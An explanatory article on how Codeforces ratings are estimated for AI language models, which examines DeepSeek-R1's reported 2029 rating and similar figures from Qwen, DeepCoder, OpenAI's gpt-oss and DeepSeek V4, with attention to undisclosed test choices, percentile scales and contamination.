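# The Codeforces ratings reported for DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight models

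## What is a Codeforces rating, and how can a model that never competed be given one?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model has a rating of 2029 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, above 96.3% of human participants.

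People get a Codeforces rating by entering contests. R1 entered none. Instead, DeepSeek gave it problems from past contests and estimated the rating its programs would have earned. Codeforces restricts the use of AI in live rounds, and *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, cites that rule as the reason its own method is for past contests only. So nearly every Codeforces rating that a developer publishes for a model is an estimate, and interpreting one takes some knowledge of how the site ranks people.

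### Contests, divisions and judging

Codeforces is a website that runs timed programming contests and gives each participant a public rating. Mike Mirzayanov created it with a group of programmers from Saratov State University in Russia. The first round, in February 2010, had 175 participants, and by 2024 the site had about 1.7 million registered accounts.

A typical round lasts about two hours. All contestants receive the same problems at the same time. Each problem states a task, the input format, and limits on running time and memory. Contestants submit programs, and Codeforces runs each one on a set of test inputs and awards points only if it passes every test.

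Rounds come in four divisions, ranging from Div. 1, which has the hardest problems and the strongest field, to Div. 4, which has the easiest problems and the weakest field. According to Quan and colleagues, Div. 1 rounds are for people rated 1900 or more. Div. 2 rounds count towards the ratings of people up to 2100, Div. 3 up to 1600 and Div. 4 up to 1400, and some combined rounds count for everybody. Problems also have ratings, set so that a person rated 1800 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 1800 at first sight. In the 2024 contests that Quan and colleagues collected, the average problem was rated 2533 in Div. 1 and 1779 in Div. 2.

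The problem page shows a few sample inputs. The other tests are hidden, and Codeforces does not fully publish them. Test writers design many of them to break programs that are almost right or slightly too slow. In ordinary Div. 1 and Div. 2 rounds, the site checks submissions against only some of the tests during the contest and runs the full set afterwards, so a contestant can lose points after the contest ends. Some problems accept more than one correct output (30 out of 100 that Quan and colleagues sampled) and need a special program to check answers.

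Speed and mistakes separate people who solve the same problems. The Codeforces user djm03178, in a tutorial on the site's scoring, describes two systems. In ordinary Div. 1 and Div. 2 rounds each problem has a starting value of x points. Whoever solves it in minute t of a round lasting d minutes, after w wrong submissions, receives

max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w)

A contestant who solves a 1,500-point problem in minute 40 of a two-hour round, after one wrong submission, gets 1,500 − 240 − 50 = 1,210 points. The same program submitted in the first minute, after the same mistake, would have earned 1,450. Educational, Div. 3 and Div. 4 rounds rank people by the number of problems they solve and break ties by a penalty of t + 10w for each solved problem, where t is the minute in which it was solved and w is the number of wrong submissions. Under either system, wrong submissions carry no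 penalty on a problem that the contestant never solves.

### From a rank to a rating

Once the round is over the points have done their work, and only the ranking affects ratings. The rating system adapts Elo, the system familiar from chess, to contests with thousands of players. Its core is the probability that participant i finishes ahead of participant j, which Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, write as

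P = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

where r_i and r_j are the two ratings. Equal ratings give one half. In his own description of the system, Mirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, puts the stronger player's chance at about 0.75 for a gap of 200 points and about 0.9 for a gap of 400.

These probabilities determine each participant's expected place, which is the sum of every other participant's chance of finishing ahead of them, plus one because the best place is 1. Before Codeforces Round 318, the user tourist, rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, and Petr, rated 3029, had an expected place of about 10.7.

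An estimated rating comes from running this calculation backwards. The estimator has the model write programs for the problems of a past contest, judges them, scores them by the contest's rules, and finds the rank m that the score would have taken among the n humans who took part. The estimated rating is the r at which m would have been the expected rank. Quan and colleagues write the condition as

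m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400)), summed over the n humans

Each term is the chance that human i beats a model rated r. The sum falls as r rises, so a computer can find r by binary search, halving the range of possible values after each guess.

An invented contest shows how this behaves. Suppose that 1,000 people took part: 500 rated 1200, 300 rated 1600 and 200 rated 2000. For a model rated 2000 the sum is

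500/(1 + 10^2) + 300/(1 + 10^1) + 200/(1 + 10^0) = 5.0 + 27.3 + 100.0 = 132.3

A model whose programs would have come 132nd therefore gets a rating of about 2000. Other ratings give these ranks:

| Rating of the model | Expected to finish ahead, from the 1200s | From the 1600s | From the 2000s | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 45.5 | 150.0 | 181.8 | 377 |
| 2000 | 5.0 | 27.3 | 100.0 | 132 |
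| 2100 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 72.0 | 91 |
| 2400 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 18.2 | 22 |
| 2500 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 10.6 | 13 |

Only 41 places, about 4% of the field, separate a rating of 2000 from one of 2100, and only nine separate 2400 from 2500. Solving one more problem, or solving an easy one faster, can gain a model that many places. Ratings above 2000 are extrapolated from how rarely weaker players would be expected to win, because nobody in this field is rated that high. A real Div. 2 round has the same weakness for rating a very strong model, since its official field ends at about 2100.

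Quan and colleagues leave out the "plus one" in Mirzayanov's description, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues follow them. The omission hardly matters in the middle of a large field, and at 132nd place in the invented contest it changes the rating by about two points. At second place, however, the published equation gives about 2830 and Mirzayanov's version about 2950, so top finishes are rated slightly lower than they should be.

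### Earned and estimated ratings

An earned rating is the number Codeforces assigns to an account after rated contests, and it changes slowly. Mirzayanov explains that after each round, the site takes the geometric mean of a participant's expected and actual places and finds the rating R for which that mean would be the expected place. It then moves the old rating halfway to R and applies a small correction to keep ratings from inflating.

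A contestant rated 1600 who joined the invented field would be expected to place 378th. If they finished 91st, Codeforces would take the geometric mean of the two places, about 186, and find the rating that corresponds to it, about 1895. It would then move the contestant's rating about halfway there, to roughly 1750. An estimate based on the same result would be 2100, but to earn that rating the contestant would have to keep performing at that level in further rounds, each with new problems and a time limit.

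Estimators get a stable rating differently, by treating each contest as a separate measurement and pooling the results. Quan and colleagues take the average. If single-contest ratings have variance V, the average over k independent contests has variance V/k. An earned rating keeps fluctuating because it always gives more weight to recent contests. Quan and colleagues put its long-run variance at V, but their simplified update rule (half old rating, half new result) actually gives V/3. Averaging therefore has lower variance when there are more than three contests, but it doesn't remove the effect of a choice that shifts every contest's result in the same direction.

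### What the estimator has to decide

For an earned rating, Codeforces sets the conditions. Anyone computing an estimate has to settle them alone:

- which contests to use
- which tests to judge the programs on
- how many attempts to allow per problem
- in what order to submit the attempts
- what solving time to assume

OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, tested an early version of its model o3 on 12 contests of Div. 1 level, counting combined rounds, from December 2023 to August 2024. All of them took place after the end of the model's training data, to guard against contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in that data. Quan and colleagues excluded Div. 1 contests because most of the models they tested could not solve even the simplest problems in them. DeepSeek used ten Div. 2 contests. The same model might receive different ratings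 from these sets of contests because the problems and human competitors differ.

The safest way to test a model's programs is to submit them to Codeforces, as Quan and colleagues did. OpenAI ran what it describes as the complete tests on its own machines and checked its solutions to the hardest problems with the official judge. Unofficial tests tend to be weaker. Quan and colleagues cite figures for CodeContests, an older public collection, where about 4% of programs that pass all the tests still give wrong answers and about 42% run too slowly.

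The number of submissions can be misleading because a model may write many more programs than it submits. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem and Quan and colleagues allowed eight, both close to what a persistent human might make. But o3 wrote 1,162 candidate programs per problem, which few human contestants would do, and a learned scoring function ranked them for submission. On one problem from a December 2023 contest, only six of the 1,162 were correct. Ten picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but with the ranking, o3 solved the problem.

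The order of submissions affects the penalty because wrong submissions count only if they come before a correct one. A human submits a program, sees the verdict and tries again. If a model writes eight programs in one batch, they have no natural order, so when only one is correct, the penalty can cover anywhere from zero to seven wrong submissions, depending on where the correct one is placed.

Solving time is the most artificial of the five. Quan and colleagues assume that the model submits everything within the first minute, so it loses no points for time. OpenAI considered this sort of advantage too generous for its main result. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI noted that o3's real speed, with enough hardware, would have produced a higher rating.

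To turn the results into one number, OpenAI looked for the rating that made all the observed rankings most likely, rather than averaging. Its printed probability formula lacks the "1 +" in the denominator, so it would give each of two equally rated players a 100% chance of winning. This is probably a misprint, since OpenAI reports that the method recovered the known ratings of human contestants. Many developers publish much less detail, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues complain that reports often leave out the choice of contests and the order of submissions.

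### Above 96.3% of whom?

A percentile is the share of a stated group of human participants whose rating is lower. The group could be everyone who ever got a rating, or people who competed recently, or the field of particular contests, and the same rating lands in a different place in each. Quan and colleagues built their scale from the public ratings of all users in November 2024. OpenAI refers to Codeforces' leaderboard of active participants. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of contest problems, give percentiles among "all human contestants". Around the level that DeepSeek reported for R1, the published pairs do not line up:

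| Source | Rating | Share of the group below it |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2029 | 96.3% |
| Quan and colleagues | 2019 | 98% |
| OpenAI | 2092 | 96% |
| OpenAI | 2214 | 98% |
| Zheng, Cheng and colleagues | 1992 | 97.7% |
| Zheng, Cheng and colleagues | 2116 | 98.5% |

The gap is much wider at lower ratings. OpenAI put a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while 806 is at the 31st on the scale of Quan and colleagues. People who tried the site once probably account for much of the difference. Two newcomers commenting on Mirzayanov's first post about ratings mention having 423 and 443 points after a single contest, and the 1st to 14th percentiles on the all-users scale lie between 348 and 437. A list of active participants would leave out many such accounts, so everyone who remains would have fewer people below them.

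The percentile for a given rating also depends on the date. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) estimated a rating of 1238 for DeepMind's AlphaCode system and placed it in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. On the November 2024 scale, the same rating would put it ahead of only about 61% of users, rather than 72%. This difference is in the opposite direction, and one-time accounts cannot explain it. The paper did specify its comparison group, whereas DeepSeek wrote only of "human participants".

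## How did DeepSeek arrive at 2029 and the 96.3rd percentile?

DeepSeek describes the test behind both numbers in one sentence, in Appendix D.1 of the expanded January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The company says it used problems from ten Div. 2 contests and "expert-crafted test cases", then calculated "the expected ratings and percentages of competitors".

According to the appendix's general notes on benchmarks, R1 wrote 16 answers to each Codeforces problem, each limited to 32,768 tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so the model chose each token with some randomness but ignored the least likely ones. Always choosing the most likely token had made long answers repetitive and caused results to vary widely between training checkpoints. The Div. 2 contests that Quan and colleagues collected had 6.5 problems on average, so ten such contests would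 contain about 65 problems, and R1 would have written about 1,040 programs for them.

Three versions of the paper give the same rating and percentile. The first, from January 2025, had a single appendix, which listed the contributors. The version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), came with a long supplement on training and evaluation. Its sentence about the Codeforces test is identical to the one in the January 2026 version.

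### What the description leaves out

| Choice | What DeepSeek discloses | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | Ten, all Div. 2 | Names and dates |
| Tests | "Expert-crafted" | Who wrote them, and how they handle problems with several correct outputs |
| Attempts | 16 samples per problem | How many samples count as submissions |
| Order | Nothing | Whether wrong samples cost points |
| Solving time | Nothing | Whether R1 loses any points for time |
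| Prompt and programming language | Nothing | Both |

The missing prompt stands out because the Nature supplement gives the evaluation settings for 15 other benchmarks or groups of benchmarks. The programming language also affects ratings, because C++ programs run faster than Python ones. All the models Quan and colleagues compared in the two languages got higher ratings in C++.

How DeepSeek scored the 16 samples could affect the rating most. DeepSeek uses them to compute pass@1, the average share of single attempts that are correct, but a contest doesn't score fractions of a solution. Suppose that two of the 16 programs for a 1,500-point problem are correct, and ignore the deduction for time. If DeepSeek treated each sample as a separate run through the contest, with one submission per problem, R1 would solve this problem in an eighth of the runs and earn 188 points on average. If DeepSeek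 submitted the samples in random order until one passed, R1 would solve the problem every time, after 4.7 wrong submissions on average, and earn about 1,267 points, nearly seven times as many. The one-submission reading is more natural because DeepSeek relies on pass@1 elsewhere, but the appendix doesn't confirm it.

DeepSeek gives no error bar either. Bold type in its tables marks statistically significant results (a t-test with p < 0.01), but DeepSeek doesn't say in the captions which results it compared. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points from one contest to another, which suggests a standard error of roughly 95 to 158 points for an average over ten contests. R1 may well be steadier than the models they tested, most of which solved very few problems. Still, ten other Div. 2 contests could easily have produced 1930 or 2130,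 especially as R1's rating is close to the 2100 limit for Div. 2, where estimates are very sensitive to rank.

### The other models, and the percentiles

DeepSeek published ratings for five other models alongside R1's. The table below also gives their results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems mostly from the sites LeetCode and AtCoder, and the percentile each rating reaches on Quan and colleagues' November 2024 scale of all users.

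| Model | Rating | Percentile, DeepSeek | Percentile, Quan and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 717 | 20.3 | 24 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 759 | 23.6 | 27 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1134 | 58.7 | 54 | 36.2 |
| o1-mini | 1820 | 93.4 | 96 | 53.8 |
| o1-1217 | 2061 | 96.6 | 98 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029 | 96.3 | 98 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek took the results for o1-1217, the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, from OpenAI's official reports instead of running the model itself because, it says, access is difficult from mainland China. The closest comparison in the table therefore combines two companies' measurements, which possibly used different contests, tests and scoring rules. Even if the procedures were identical, o1-1217's 32-point lead would give it only a 55% chance of finishing ahead of R1 in a contest. The ratings support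 the claim that the two models were at a similar level, but they don't show which was better.

R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 is much more certain. The two models share a base model, DeepSeek tested both, and 895 points is far more than the choice of ten contests would plausibly produce. The o1-mini figure is harder to assess because Quan and colleagues rated that model at 1578, which is 242 points lower.

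DeepSeek's percentiles do not match the November 2024 scale. DeepSeek gives ten pairs of rating and percentile, including those for the training checkpoints discussed below, and in nine of them the percentile is one to four points lower than on that scale. For instance, DeepSeek puts a rating of 1687 at the 90.5th percentile, while Quan and colleagues put 1678 at the 93rd. The exception is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek puts its rating of 1134 at the 58.7th percentile, but 1133 is only at the 54th on the November 2024 scale.

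Leaving out people who tried the site once would lower all the percentiles, so it cannot explain the exception. The ratings in DeepSeek's comparison group must have been distributed differently. About 35% of the group lay between the ratings of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, compared with 27% of all users in November 2024. DeepSeek didn't use OpenAI's comparison group either, because OpenAI put a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while DeepSeek put a lower rating, 759, at the 23.6th.

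The 96.3rd percentile may compare R1 with the people who took part in the ten contests. DeepSeek refers to "percentages of competitors" when describing its method, and in the first version of the paper it describes R1 as "outperforming 96.3% human participants in the competition". But in later versions it describes the same 96.3% as a result "on the Codeforces platform", which sounds more like a ranking of all users. The choice of comparison group affects how exceptional R1 appears. On DeepSeek's figures, 3.7% of the group rank above it, while on the November 2024 scale only about 2% do.

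### The jump at the end of training

DeepSeek also published ratings for a separate model, R1-Zero, and for three earlier checkpoints of R1. It trained R1-Zero from the base model by reinforcement learning alone, in which the model tries many problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand worked examples (Dev1), then applied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems (Dev2). It then retrained the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that the earlier checkpoint had answered correctly (Dev3). A last round of reinforcement learning, on a mixture of reasoning and general requests, produced R1.

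| Model | Rating | Change | Percentile | LiveCodeBench (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 1444 | | 80.4 | 50.0 | |
| Dev1 | 1534 | +90 | 84.5 | 57.5 | +7.5 |
| Dev2 | 1687 | +153 | 90.5 | 63.5 | +6.0 |
| Dev3 | 1746 | +59 | 92.1 | 64.6 | +1.1 |
| R1 | 2029 | +283 | 96.3 | 65.9 | +1.3 |

The last round added 283 rating points, almost half of the difference between R1-Zero and R1, yet the LiveCodeBench result barely changed. The pass rate on that benchmark's hard problems rose from 33.2% to 34.4%. DeepSeek calls the round's gains in code and mathematics marginal, and says the main improvements were in following instructions and satisfying users. But a gain of 283 points isn't marginal, because it would give the final model an 84% chance of finishing ahead of Dev3 in a contest. The percentile rose by only about four points, which makes the gain look smaller.

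In DeepSeek's other results, LiveCodeBench scores and Codeforces ratings are only loosely related, which explains part of the puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats DeepSeek-V3 on LiveCodeBench, 38.9% to 36.2%, but its Codeforces rating is 417 points lower. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers solves 53.1% of LiveCodeBench and has a rating of 1481, while o1-mini solves 53.8% and has a rating of 1820. Solving one more problem per round can also raise a Codeforces rating far more than it raises a pass rate.

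The jump could also be due to chance. If each rating had a standard error of 95 to 158 points and the errors were independent, the difference between two checkpoints would have a standard error of about 134 to 224 points, and the jump would be 1.3 to 2.1 standard errors. However, if DeepSeek used the same ten contests for both checkpoints, much of this noise would cancel out and the jump would be harder to attribute to chance.

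The last round may also have changed something that affects Codeforces ratings but not LiveCodeBench scores. R1 followed instructions better than Dev3 and scored 53.3% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing in several languages, compared with Dev3's 44.8%. A model that more often chose C++, or more reliably produced a complete program in the required format, could gain rating points without becoming much better at algorithms. DeepSeek published nothing about the programs' language or formatting that would confirm this.

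Or the test conditions may have changed. In the first version of the paper, R1-Zero scored 71.0% on the mathematics contest AIME 2024 and 73.3% on the science test GPQA Diamond. In later versions, those scores are 77.9% and 75.8%, but its Codeforces rating is still 1444. So DeepSeek apparently updated some results and kept others, and the checkpoint ratings may not all come from the same round of testing.

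The 283-point jump from Dev3 to R1 is more surprising because the last round of training used rewards based on human preferences as well as rewards for correct answers. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek found that a model's score from its preference-based reward system could rise while its pass@1 on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek limited this risk by using preference rewards only briefly, but they are an unlikely source of the gain. DeepSeek has not published the two models' ranks in each of the ten contests, which would show whether the gain was broad or came from a few contests.

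### Why the same model also has a rating of 1530

In May 2025 DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1. DeepSeek's model card for the update lists ratings of 1530 for the original R1 and 1930 for R1-0528, in a row labeled "Codeforces-Div1". NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), a catalogue page for the model, reproduces the card.

The label on 1530 indicates that the rating comes from Div. 1 contests, whereas 2029 comes from Div. 2, so the 499-point difference does not appear to be a downward revision. If the ratings were comparable, the update, at 1930, would be worse at programming contests than the original, at 2029, although it improved on all three of the card's other coding benchmarks. DeepSeek also kept 2029 in both later versions of the paper, months after it had published 1530.

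The rating formula allows for the strength of the opponents, so in principle the division should not matter, but a model near the bottom of a strong field is hard to rate. In a Div. 1 round with 1,000 people all rated 2200, a model in 900th place would receive an estimated rating of about 1818, and one in 980th place about 1524. If almost everyone solves the first problem, a model that fails to solve it could fall 80 places. Quan and colleagues saw a gap in the same direction when they rated o1-mini at 1541 on Div. 2 contests and 1197 on rounds that combined Div. 1 and Div. 2.

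The division may not account for all 499 points. The card does not list the contests, their dates or the tests. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek boosts AI competition with R1 model upgrade* (2025) reported that the release came without technical documentation. The card's sampling settings match the paper's, except that the card allows answers of up to 64,000 tokens instead of 32,768. If the longer limit made any difference, it should have helped R1.

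Newer problems could have lowered the rating if R1 had seen some of the older ones in training. The card provides a weak check on this. It extends the LiveCodeBench test by four months, to May 2025, and R1's score falls only from 65.9% to 63.5%. If each month contributed the same number of problems, R1 solved about 60% of the added ones. That decline is modest, but LiveCodeBench is only loosely related to Codeforces, where the decline could have been larger.

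The two figures show that one developer can test the same model and get ratings almost 500 points apart, depending on the contests and other conditions. The gap doesn't mean that 2029 was a mistake or that R1 became weaker. The card's 400-point gain from the original R1 to the update is more informative, because both ratings carry the same label.

### Could R1 have seen the problems before?

DeepSeek took two main precautions against contamination. R1's base model has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so its original training data should not include anything later. DeepSeek also removed any text that shared a 10-gram (ten consecutive words or tokens) with a test question or a reference solution. The filter removed about six million texts in mathematics alone.

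A cutoff prevents contamination only from contests held after it, and DeepSeek has not dated its ten contests. If they took place before July 2024, the original training data could have contained discussions of the problems and other people's solutions. The filter would catch exact copies, but DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter cannot catch paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may therefore be contaminated. A translated problem statement or a solution with different variable names could pass through.

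The later stages of training raise a separate concern, because they used competition problems directly. According to the Nature supplement, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder for the worked examples at the start of R1's training. The reinforcement learning data included 17,000 algorithm problems similar to those on Codeforces and LeetCode. Training on old contest problems is legitimate, and human contestants practise the same way. But DeepSeek gives no cutoff date for the code problems, though it says its mathematics data came only from competitions before 2023. Without the problems' dates or names, nobody outside the company can check that the ten test contests were absent.

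The supplement also explains how DeepSeek replaced the hidden tests for its training problems. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek discarded inputs on which known correct solutions failed, and kept sets that exposed known wrong ones. For the evaluation, the supplement mentions only the "expert-crafted" tests and does not report whether DeepSeek checked them against the official judge. If these tests were weaker than the hidden ones, some of R1's accepted programs would have failed in a real contest, and its rating would be too high.

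R1's final rating would also be somewhat too high if DeepSeek had used the ten test contests to decide which version of the model to keep, even without any leaked problems. DeepSeek monitored Codeforces performance during at least one training experiment but does not identify the problems it used. It names AIME as its primary validation set for early development.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to peer reviewers' comments, including the kinds of data it had used for training. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* presents a commentary from the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence, which objects that the disclosure of training data is still opaque and that the work is difficult to reproduce.

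DeepSeek addressed the problem of leaked questions in mathematics by testing R1 on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 79.8% in AIME 2024. DeepSeek reports no comparable Codeforces rating from contests it identifies as new.

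## What have other open-weight developers reported, and are the figures comparable?

By the end of April 2025, three months after R1's release, the Qwen team and the team behind DeepCoder, a small model, had published Codeforces ratings for their models. OpenAI published ratings for its open-weight gpt-oss models in August. The published ratings rose from about 2000 to 3471 in 20 months, but the developers did not all run the same test, and most barely described the one they ran.

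In the table, "not stated" means that the developer's account of the test leaves the detail out. Every developer tested its own model.

| Model | Released | Rating | Contests | Submissions per problem | Tools | Developer and tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 2029 (96.3rd percentile) | Ten, Div. 2 | Not stated | Not stated | DeepSeek |
| DeepCoder-14B | Apr 2025 | 1936 (95.3rd percentile) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Agentica and Together AI |
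| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | 2056 | CodeElo's | Eight, under CodeElo's rules | Not stated | Alibaba (Qwen) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 1930 | Div. 1, number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | Jul 2025 | 2134 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Alibaba (Qwen) |
| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 2230, or 2516 with tools | Not stated | Not stated | Terminal, for the higher rating | OpenAI |
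| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 2463, or 2622 with tools | Not stated | Not stated | Terminal, for the higher rating | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 2386 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Dec 2025 | 2701 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 2816 (high effort), 3052 (maximum) | 14, Div. 1 | Ten | Not stated | DeepSeek |
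| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 2919 (high effort), 3206 (maximum) | 14, Div. 1 | Ten | Not stated | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Jul 2026 | 3289 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, updated | Aug 2026 | 3348 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sep 2026 | 3471 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | DeepSeek |

### Qwen, DeepCoder and OpenAI

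The Qwen3 Technical Report names CodeElo as the source of its Codeforces ratings, which makes Qwen3's 2056 easier to interpret than most of the others. The report compares it with 2029 for R1. DeepSeek published the same number, so Qwen seems to have copied it instead of running R1 through CodeElo. Even on identical contests, a 27-point lead would give Qwen3 only a 54% chance of finishing ahead of R1.

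Qwen continued to publish ratings at least until its July 2025 update. The model card for that update lists 2134 under the name "CFEval" and still lists the original model at 2056 in the same row, which suggests that only the test's name had changed.

The research group Agentica and the company Together AI made DeepCoder-14B by taking the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and training it further with reinforcement learning on programming problems. DeepCoder's rating of 1936 appears to put it only 93 points behind R1, a model almost 50 times its size. But DeepSeek rated the model that DeepCoder started from at 1481, while the DeepCoder team rated it at 1791, a difference of 310 points for the same weights. By the DeepCoder team's own measurements, the extra training added 145 points, whereas subtracting DeepSeek's figure from 1936 would give 455.

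DeepCoder's percentile looks closer to DeepSeek's scale than to the one Quan and colleagues built from all users. DeepSeek put a rating of 1820 at the 93.4th percentile and 2029 at the 96.3rd, and DeepCoder's 95.3rd percentile for a rating of 1936 falls between them. On the all-users scale, a rating of 1820 is already at the 96th percentile.

OpenAI rated its gpt-oss models with and without a terminal, in which a model can run its program before submitting it. Human contestants do this too, so allowing it is reasonable. The terminal raised gpt-oss-120b's rating by 159 points and gpt-oss-20b's by 286. With a terminal, gpt-oss-20b has a higher rating (2516) than gpt-oss-120b without one (2463), so a reader who didn't know which setting a developer had used could rank the two models in the wrong order.

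### How DeepSeek tested V4

In April 2026 DeepSeek released preview versions of two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), answers most of the questions that the R1 paper left open. DeepSeek collected 14 Div. 1 contests from May to November 2025, with 114 problems in total, and then did the following:

1. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem.
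2. DeepSeek drew ten of the 32 at random and put them in random order, as if a contestant had submitted them one after another.
3. It judged them on tests written by experts.
4. It scored solved problems by OpenAI's rule for o3, which borrows the median human score.
5. DeepSeek converted the total score into a rank and the rank into a rating.
6. It took the expected rating over all possible draws and orders, and averaged the results of the 14 contests.

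Allowing ten submissions helps a model much more on hard problems than on easy ones. If only one of the 32 programs is correct, a random draw of ten includes it 31% of the time. With two correct programs the chance of drawing at least one is 53%, and with four it is 80%. So a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight will usually get credit for it, though with a penalty for earlier failures. DeepSeek's method is still less generous than OpenAI's test of o3, because DeepSeek picked the ten submissions at random instead of ranking the candidates first.

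DeepSeek does not name the contests or the programming language, or say whether the experts' tests agree with the official judge. It also does not explain what score the model gets for a problem that no human solved, which Div. 1 rounds sometimes include. The contests ended about five months before the release, and the description of the test gives no cutoff date for the training data, so the contest dates alone cannot rule out contamination.

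Another difficulty is that, at ratings this high, a difference of one place in a contest can change the rating calculated from it by more than 100 points. Suppose a Div. 1 round has 900 people rated 2100, 90 rated 2600 and ten rated 3200. We would expect about nine of them to finish ahead of a model rated 3206, and about three ahead of one rated 3471. The equation that Quan and colleagues use gives a rating of about 3450 for third place, 3530 for second and 3660 for first.

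The small difference between the published formulas also matters when a model finishes first. Mirzayanov's version adds one to the sum, so the winner's expected place equals 1 only if nobody has any chance of finishing ahead, which is impossible at any finite rating. Anyone averaging ratings over contests therefore has to cap such results or use another formula. That choice could change the average considerably for a model that sometimes wins, but DeepSeek refers only to "the standard Codeforces rating system".

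### The effect of thinking effort

V4 has three modes, which differ in how long the model reasons before it answers. DeepSeek published Codeforces ratings for two of them, with the same contests and scoring:

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort | Gain | Change on LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 2816 | 3052 | +236 | 88.4 to 91.6 |
| V4-Pro | 2919 | 3206 | +287 | 89.8 to 93.5 |

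Each model has the same weights in both columns, yet V4-Pro at maximum effort would have an 84% chance of finishing ahead of V4-Pro at high effort. Effort also matters more than model size here. V4-Flash at maximum effort is rated 133 points higher than V4-Pro at high effort, although V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters.

The high and maximum effort modes differ in several ways. DeepSeek gave the model a context window of 128,000 tokens at high effort and 384,000 at maximum, and trained the maximum mode with weaker penalties for long answers. According to DeepSeek's model card, the maximum mode also uses a special system prompt. The gains therefore reflect the whole mode and don't show how much the longer window contributed.

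OpenAI's figures show an even wider range. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b has a rating of 1595 at low effort, 2205 at medium and 2463 at high, a spread of 868 points. A reasoning model's rating means little without the effort level, and headline figures usually come from the highest setting.

V4.1-Flash takes an effort value from 1 to 100, and DeepSeek got the model's Codeforces rating of 3471 at 100. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide for vLLM, software that many people use to run open-weight models, states that the model runs at 50 if the user sets nothing. DeepSeek charted the model's results at several effort levels on other benchmarks but not on Codeforces, so its rating at the default setting is unknown.

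### From V4 to V4.1

DeepSeek's September report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives ratings of 3471 for the new model, 3348 for V4-Pro and 3289 for V4-Flash. The V4-Pro rating is 142 points higher than in April and the V4-Flash rating is 237 points higher, because both are for later versions. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates the later V4-Pro to August 13 and the later V4-Flash to July 31, and its scores for them match the September report's on every shared benchmark except AutomationBench.

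DeepSeek says that the July version of V4-Flash has the same architecture and size as the preview and differs only in the later stages of training. If the test stayed the same, retraining alone raised the model's rating by 237 points. But in the September report, DeepSeek calls the test an "internal benchmark" and doesn't say in the evaluation section whether it used the same 14 contests. No model version appears in both sets of ratings. If DeepSeek had retested the April version of V4-Pro, a result near 3206 would have shown that the two tests were equivalent.

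The September report also lacks the comparison with other companies that the April report included. In April, DeepSeek listed 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3052 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that an open model had matched a closed one on this task for the first time. DeepSeek's 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to show which model was better, but it supports the word "matched". In September, the Codeforces cells are blank for all other companies' models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 3471 figure therefore supports claims about DeepSeek's own progress, but not about a lead over other companies.

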